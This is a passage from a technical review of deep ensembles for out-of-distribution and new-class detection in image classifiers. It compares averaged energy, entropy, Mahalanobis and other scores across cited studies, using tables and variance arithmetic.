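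A less flattering possibility is that the "new" classes weren't new to the pre-trained network. A network pre-trained with a coyote label has already learned to recognise coyotes, even if its final output layer has no coyote class. In the 2022 revision of their paper, Țifrea and colleagues argue that ImageNet-21K contains the CIFAR classes, and they tested a pre-trained transformer on other datasets as well. They let it use whichever detection score worked best on each dataset. It scored 97% on the split of CIFAR-10, but 89% on the split of SVHN digits, below the 92% of an ordinary ensemble of small networks, and 54% on two sets of chest X-rays.

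Better features can help much more than adding ensemble members, but only where the pre-training covers the distinctions between the new classes and the known ones. EVA02-L's recent results on SSB-hard may also depend on this coverage.

### Does better accuracy bring better detection?

An ensemble usually classifies images from known classes more accurately than one network, and more accurate classifiers seem to be better at detecting new classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on some classes of small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and tested them on the rest. Accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.95. On Tiny ImageNet, they raised accuracy step by step with longer training, stronger augmentation and finally an ensemble, and AUROC rose with it.

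An ImageNet study used 1,000 new classes similar to the known ones and 1,000 less similar ones. Across many architectures, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and detection of new ones was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both. If higher accuracy causes better detection, an ensemble's extra accuracy should help detect similar classes at least as much as less similar ones, contrary to the common summary that ensembles help less with similar classes.

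Contamination lowers the scores of better classifiers more than those of worse ones, so it may have weakened the measured ImageNet correlations. The effect could be largest in the easy set, where more than half of the images show a known class.

Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why more accurate classifiers are better at detecting new classes, but this explanation is incomplete. They argue that a classifier that generalises well should have confidence that matches its chance of being right, so low confidence should indicate a class it wasn't trained on. But calibration only describes predictions on known classes. A classifier could be right on 97% of the ID images that it labels with 97% confidence and still label a coyote, a class it wasn't trained on, "wolf" with 97% confidence. More accurate networks may also have learned finer features.

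Fort and colleagues' results show that high accuracy alone doesn't ensure good near-OOD detection. The larger ResNet was slightly more accurate than the vision transformer (91.6% against 91.0%), but its near-OOD detection with MSP was 8 points worse. Vaze and colleagues also found that a vision transformer didn't fit their trend, and they note that its pre-training had included the supposedly unseen classes.

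### A single network misses the coyote too

These explanations also apply to a single network, which is trained on the same labels, gives uncertain predictions on the same huskies and predicts from the same known classes. Li and colleagues got their 53.7% on dogs from one network with a feature-based score, so replacing softmax probabilities with another score doesn't avoid the problem either.

In Xia and Bouganis's results, the AUROC of a single network's entropy was 11.5 points lower on their near-OOD set than on iNaturalist, and the AUROC of the ensemble's entropy was 11.4 points lower. The ensemble's lower AUROC on the near-OOD set therefore came from a difficulty that its members already had.

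The ensemble in the first OpenOOD benchmark had the highest near-OOD score of any method on CIFAR-100, but a detector can rank first on images that all detectors perform poorly on. An ensemble's advantage over a single network can also be small. On the near-OOD set used by Xia and Bouganis, ensemble entropy had an FPR@95 of 80.9%, compared with 82.3% for one network.

Some near-OOD errors shouldn't count against a detector. Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that their network most often took for CIFAR-100 classes and found a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Many of the "automobiles" were vans, which CIFAR-100 includes under "bus". When they sorted CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images themselves, their AUROC was about 96%.

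## Averaging post-hoc scores over the members

An ensemble can be combined with a post-hoc detector such as energy. Energy needs only one trained network, so each member can compute its own energy and the ensemble can use the mean. A table with "deep ensemble" in one row and "energy" in another compares several networks scored by their softmax probabilities with one network scored by its logits, but leaves out several networks scored by their logits. Average entropy, which did about as well as ensemble entropy with 200 ImageNet classes, is already a score averaged over the members.

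### Which numbers line up across members

The labels fix the order of the logits, so the third logit, for example, belongs to the same class in every member. Members trained with the same recipe also tend to have logits of similar size, so their energies can usually be averaged directly.

Features don't line up across members because nothing in training fixes their order. If two features swap places along with their output weights, the network's predictions stay the same. Suppose member A's two features respond to fur and wheels, in that order, and member B's respond to wheels and fur. A cat then has features (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, and a truck has (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each member separates the two images, but averaging the features over the members gives (0.5, 0.5) for both.

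It is safer to compute a distance within each member's feature space and average the distances, but this requires storing separate statistics for each member. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score needs about 6 million numbers per member, roughly a quarter as many as the network has parameters. Nearest-neighbour detection needs about 2.6 billion per member.

The scores also need similar spreads, because a member whose scores vary more has more influence on the average. Adding the same amount to one member's score on every image doesn't change the ranking. Suppose member A's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are 1 higher on average for OOD images, while member B's have a standard deviation of 10 and carry no information. If the scores are normally distributed and uncorrelated, A has an AUROC of 76.0% and B has 50%. The plain average of the two has an AUROC of only 52.8%,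 because most of its variation is B's noise.

Standardising each member's scores fixes most of this and needs no OOD data. The mean and standard deviation are computed on held-out ID images, then the mean is subtracted from each score and the result is divided by the standard deviation. The average of the standardised scores has an AUROC of 69.1%, below A alone but well above the plain average. Unlike the feature norm, the Mahalanobis score already includes some of this correction, because its covariance matrix cancels any overall rescaling of the features.

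### What averaging does to AUROC

Averaging helps by cancelling the part of the scores that differs between members for no good reason. How much it cancels depends on the correlation r between two members' scores, measured separately among ID images and among OOD images. If every member's scores have variance σ², the mean of M of them has variance

(1/M²) [ Mσ² + M(M − 1) rσ² ] = σ² [ r + (1 − r)/M ]

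The first term in the left-hand bracket comes from the members' own variances and the second from their covariances. As M grows, (1 − r)/M approaches zero but r remains. If a blurred photograph of a dog raises the energy in every member, it contributes to r, and adding members doesn't remove that contribution.

If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and d is the gap between the group means in standard deviations. Averaging reduces the standard deviation without changing the gap between the means, so d grows. The table starts from d = 1 and gives AUROC in per cent.

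| Correlation between members | 1 member | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit on members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 83.0 | 84.1 |
| 0.9 | 76.0 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 77.1 | 77.2 |

At a correlation of 0.9, adding an unlimited number of members raises the AUROC by only 1.2 points, less than adding a second member does at a correlation of 0.5. If d is zero, meaning that OOD and ID images get the same score on average, the AUROC stays at 50% whatever the correlation. Averaging energy therefore can't help separate a coyote from a wolf if every member gives them the same energy.

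### Averaged energy with 200 ImageNet classes

In 2022, Xia and Bouganis averaged post-hoc scores over the five ResNet-50s they had used to test disagreement. The table shows AUROC in per cent, with the mean over all nine OOD datasets in the bottom row.

| OOD dataset | One network's entropy | Ensemble entropy | One network's energy | Averaged energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 (near-OOD) | 78.2 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
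| Caltech-45 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 86.2 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 88.3 |
| iNaturalist | 89.6 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.4 |
| Mean of all nine | 86.0 | 88.2 | 88.6 | 90.2 |

Averaged energy had the best overall mean of the scores tested, 2.0 points above ensemble entropy. But on the near-OOD set it was 2.1 points worse than ensemble entropy and slightly worse than the entropy of a single network.

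Averaged energy trailed ensemble entropy on near-OOD data because energy is the weaker score there. With a single network, it was 2.2 points behind entropy. Averaging energy over the members improved on one network by a similar amount on near-OOD and far-OOD data, between 1.6 and 1.9 points on each of the four datasets listed separately. How averaged energy ranked against ensemble entropy therefore depended on whether energy or entropy suited the dataset better.

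The ranking on near-OOD also depends on the measure. Averaged energy had a marginally better FPR@95 than ensemble entropy (80.5% against 80.9%), but both figures are so poor that the difference hardly matters.

If the members' energy scores were normally distributed, the improvement from one member to five would imply a correlation between members of about 0.83 on the near-OOD set and 0.82 on iNaturalist. With a correlation that high, averaging over an unlimited number of members would reach only about 78.1% on near-OOD, below the 79.7% that ensemble entropy achieved with five. Real energies aren't exactly normal, so these figures are estimates, but they suggest that adding more members wouldn't close the gap.

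Xia and Bouganis explain the gain by treating each member as an OOD detector. Members make different mistakes, so when one member's energy fails to distinguish an unfamiliar image, averaging it with the others' energies can correct the error. They support this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that if a linear formula turns each score into a probability that the image is OOD, the log loss of the averaged probability can't exceed the members' average log loss.

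That guarantee applies only to log loss, and it compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best one. AUROC can still fall below the members' average, as it did with the two unequal spreads above (52.8% against an average of 63%). Still, unlike the idea that disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs, the explanation correctly predicts a benefit from averaging energies, a score with no disagreement term.

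### From one network to four

The gain could be specific to energy or to that set of networks. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of detectors using five DenseNet-121 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. The networks had nearly identical validation accuracies, between 74.2% and 74.5%.

The five networks differed in how well they detected OOD images. The second column below gives their lowest and highest FPR@95 on iNaturalist, defined here as the share of OOD images accepted when 95% of ID images are accepted. The other columns give AUROC for one network and for four combined. RankFeat removes the strongest component of an image's feature matrix before computing the energy score.

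| Detector | FPR@95 of single networks, iNaturalist | iNaturalist, one / four networks | Textures, one / four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.7 to 61.0 | 87.0 / 88.9 | 80.6 / 82.1 |
| Energy | 52.9 to 60.9 | 89.1 / 91.6 | 86.8 / 89.8 |
| GradNorm | 66.9 to 77.1 | 78.4 / 82.3 | 77.7 / 81.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.4 to 93.3 | 62.4 / 72.4 | 67.2 / 81.8 |
| RankFeat | 46.6 to 84.7 | 84.2 / 91.8 | 91.9 / 96.4 |

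Whether energy or RankFeat performs better depends on which of these networks is used. On one network, energy had an FPR@95 of 53.3% and RankFeat had 84.7%, but on another, energy had 60.9% and RankFeat had 46.6%. This is a good reason to distrust small differences between detectors in tables based on a single ResNet-50, including the ImageNet-1K results in OpenOOD.

Every detector improved with four networks. MSP improved least, with its average FPR@95 on iNaturalist falling from 58.4% to 53.4%. Most of the benefit came from the first networks added. By the variance formula, the second network should provide about two thirds of the variance reduction that four provide, and the fourth about a ninth. Their measured shares of MSP's AUROC gain on iNaturalist were close to this, at 67% and 10%.

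Combining networks changed the rank of some scores but not others. On iNaturalist, RankFeat went from clearly behind energy to level with it, while Mahalanobis gained 10 points but was still last. On T2T-ViT-14, a vision transformer, combining two networks raised energy from 81.9% to 88.2% on iNaturalist, which was still below the 89.4% for MSP on a single network. It is better to choose a suitable score first and then average it.

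Ensembling a strong network with a weaker one doesn't always improve detection. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and energy as the score, a ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 88.4% on SVHN and a larger Wide ResNet had 96.4%. The ensemble of the two had 95.6%, which is 7.2 points above the ResNet-18 but 0.8 points below the Wide ResNet.

None of the OOD datasets in this work is near-OOD under the OpenOOD v1.5 grouping. For ImageNet, they are iNaturalist, Textures and two scene datasets, including the heavily contaminated Places. The results are therefore good evidence of a gain on far-OOD detection, but provide little evidence about near-OOD detection.

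### Averaging before or after the score

Fang and colleagues average the logits or features over the ensemble members and then compute one score, except with GradNorm, where they average the members' gradient norms. Xia and Bouganis compute an energy for each member and average the energies, which isn't equivalent to averaging before scoring.

Suppose two members have logits (4, 0) and (0, 4), so they predict opposite classes. Each has an energy of −4.02, so their average energy is also −4.02. Averaging the logits first gives (2, 2), whose higher energy of −2.69 makes the input look more out-of-distribution. If both members had logits of (4, 0), either order would give −4.02. The energy of averaged logits therefore rises when members disagree, much as ensemble entropy does, while averaged energy does not reflect the disagreement, much like average entropy. This sensitivity isn't obviously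 an advantage, since disagreement added little for the five ResNet-50s.

Averaging the features first ought to fail, by the fur-and-wheels argument, yet the Mahalanobis score improved. High dimensions may explain this. Take a test image and a training image, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between their features in the two members. The squared distance between the summed features is

‖Δ₁ + Δ₂‖² = ‖Δ₁‖² + ‖Δ₂‖² + 2 Δ₁ · Δ₂

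For the cat and the truck, the three terms are 2, 2 and −4, so the distance is zero. If the members are ResNet-18s with their 512 features in unrelated orders, the positive and negative products in the last term should mostly cancel, leaving a value close to the sum of the two members' own squared distances. Averaging features may therefore often work as a noisy way of averaging distances, but it requires every member to have the same number of features.

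Fang and colleagues compared their method with ZODE, which turns each network's score into a p-value and combines the p-values. Each p-value measures how extreme the score is among ID images. The figures are for four networks, averaged over the four ImageNet OOD datasets.

| Detector | Outputs averaged first, AUROC / FPR@95 | ZODE, AUROC / FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.8 / 64.1 | 84.7 / 66.1 |
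| Energy | 89.0 / 50.6 | 88.7 / 56.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.1 / 67.6 | 69.8 / 80.2 |

They conclude that averaging the outputs first is generally better. The FPR@95 results support this, but the AUROC results support it less strongly, because ZODE scores higher with MSP here and with the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 (88.6% against 87.2%). ZODE also isn't a plain average of standardised scores, so the comparison doesn't test the method in the arithmetic above.

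### A distribution of weights around each member

Replacing each member with many slight variations of itself also gives more predictions to average. Each member is a single setting of the weights, but nearby settings may fit the training data about as well. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen et al., 2025) fits a distribution around each member's weights and averages predictions over samples from it. One version, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through as training continues. Another, the Laplace approximation, varies only the last layer.

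They trained 30 networks for each task and built ensembles of up to 20. The tasks included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SVHN and the other CIFAR set as OOD data. In small ensembles, the added distributions improved both OOD detection and the fit to ID test data. With 10 or 20 members, the AUROC for OOD detection was only very slightly higher than an ordinary ensemble's, and the ID fit was worse.

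With ten members on CIFAR-100, for example, the Laplace version and the ordinary ensemble both classified 78.8% of the test images correctly. But the typical probability on the correct class (the geometric mean) fell from 46.3% with the ordinary ensemble to 45.3% with the Laplace version. Both this drop and the Laplace version's gain were small.

SWAG uses much more memory and compute. Jordahn and colleagues kept 100 snapshots of the weights per member for most networks and drew 200 sets of weights for each prediction, whereas an ordinary ten-member ensemble uses ten. They recommend the last-layer version when memory allows only a few members, and adding ordinary members otherwise.

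The variance formula may explain why the benefit is small. Networks sampled from around one solution resemble each other, so their scores are highly correlated and averaging them reduces the variance only slightly. Fang and colleagues found that combining such networks improved energy-based detection clearly less than combining independently trained ones.

### The same compute spent on one larger network

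The compute used to run five networks could instead run one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the larger network gives the same benefits. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, trained on CIFAR-10, with one wider ResNet. The two had nearly the same Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 between their improvements.

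On any image, the ensemble's Brier score equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their predictions, so the members' disagreement, measured by this variance, is also the amount gained by averaging. If a larger network improves on the same images, the variance may mostly indicate which images are difficult for a small network, rather than which are unfamiliar.

However, Abe and colleagues use "OOD" to mean covariate shift. Their test sets contain newly collected, differently sourced or artificially corrupted photographs of the known classes. The result is strong evidence about accuracy and calibration on such images, but it doesn't show that a larger network matches an ensemble at detecting new classes. They also concede that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

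Fang and colleagues did test new classes, comparing ensembles with single networks that had about the same total number of parameters. Three DenseNet-121s (24 million parameters in total) beat one ResNet-50 (26 million) with most detectors. With energy, for example, the ensemble scored 91.4% on iNaturalist and 89.5% on Textures, against 89.4% and 86.0% for the ResNet-50. With CIFAR-10, three ResNet-18s scored far below one Wide ResNet on SVHN, at 88.0% against 95.8%, but slightly above it on Textures and Places365.

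The ensembles and single models had equal parameter counts but needed different amounts of compute to train. On ImageNet, the three DenseNets took 183 hours on four GPUs, and the ResNet-50 took 49 hours on the same number. On CIFAR-10, the single Wide ResNet took longer, at 4.0 hours against 2.3 for the three ResNet-18s. With energy scores, the model or ensemble that trained longer did better overall on ImageNet, and did better by a wide margin on SVHN.

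Xia and Bouganis (2023) came closest to a fair test in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained five sizes each of two efficient convolutional networks, EfficientNet and MobileNet-V2, on ImageNet, and plotted FPR@95 against computation per image for single networks and for pairs scored by averaged energy. Larger single networks tended to detect OOD images better, though on iNaturalist a larger EfficientNet was sometimes worse. Pairs consistently did better than their own members. Both OOD datasets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, are far-OOD in version 1.5, so these results may not hold for near-OOD.

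The same work also reduces the computation that pairs need. The first network scores every image, and the second runs only if that score falls in a window around the threshold, where a second score could change the decision. If the second network runs on the 20% of ID images nearest to the threshold, ID data needs an average of about 1.2 network runs per image instead of 2. The saving shrinks when many inputs are OOD, because their scores often fall in the window too. Xia and Bouganis corrected for this by resetting the window with unlabelled test data, and the pairs then matched or beat single networks that used similar computation in every case.

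None of three newer studies compares an ordinary deep ensemble with a single network that uses the same amount of computation on new classes. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) pairs a large network with a much smaller one and averages their logits, using weights fitted on validation data. With 10% to 20% more computation than the large network alone, the pair was more accurate and better at flagging its own mistakes. The paper's shifted test sets, like those of Abe and colleagues, contain known classes.

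BatchEnsemble uses fewer resources than a deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights. According to *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), BatchEnsemble closely matched a single network on CIFAR-10 in both accuracy and OOD detection. Its members probably share too many weights for averaging to help.

*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) compares a five-member ensemble, which needs five forward passes, with MoDEX, which represents several "expert opinions" inside one network and needs only one. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the two scored almost the same on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set (89.2 for the ensemble and 89.3 for MoDEX, where higher is better). On SVHN, the far-OOD set, the ensemble scored 84.8 and MoDEX 91.6.
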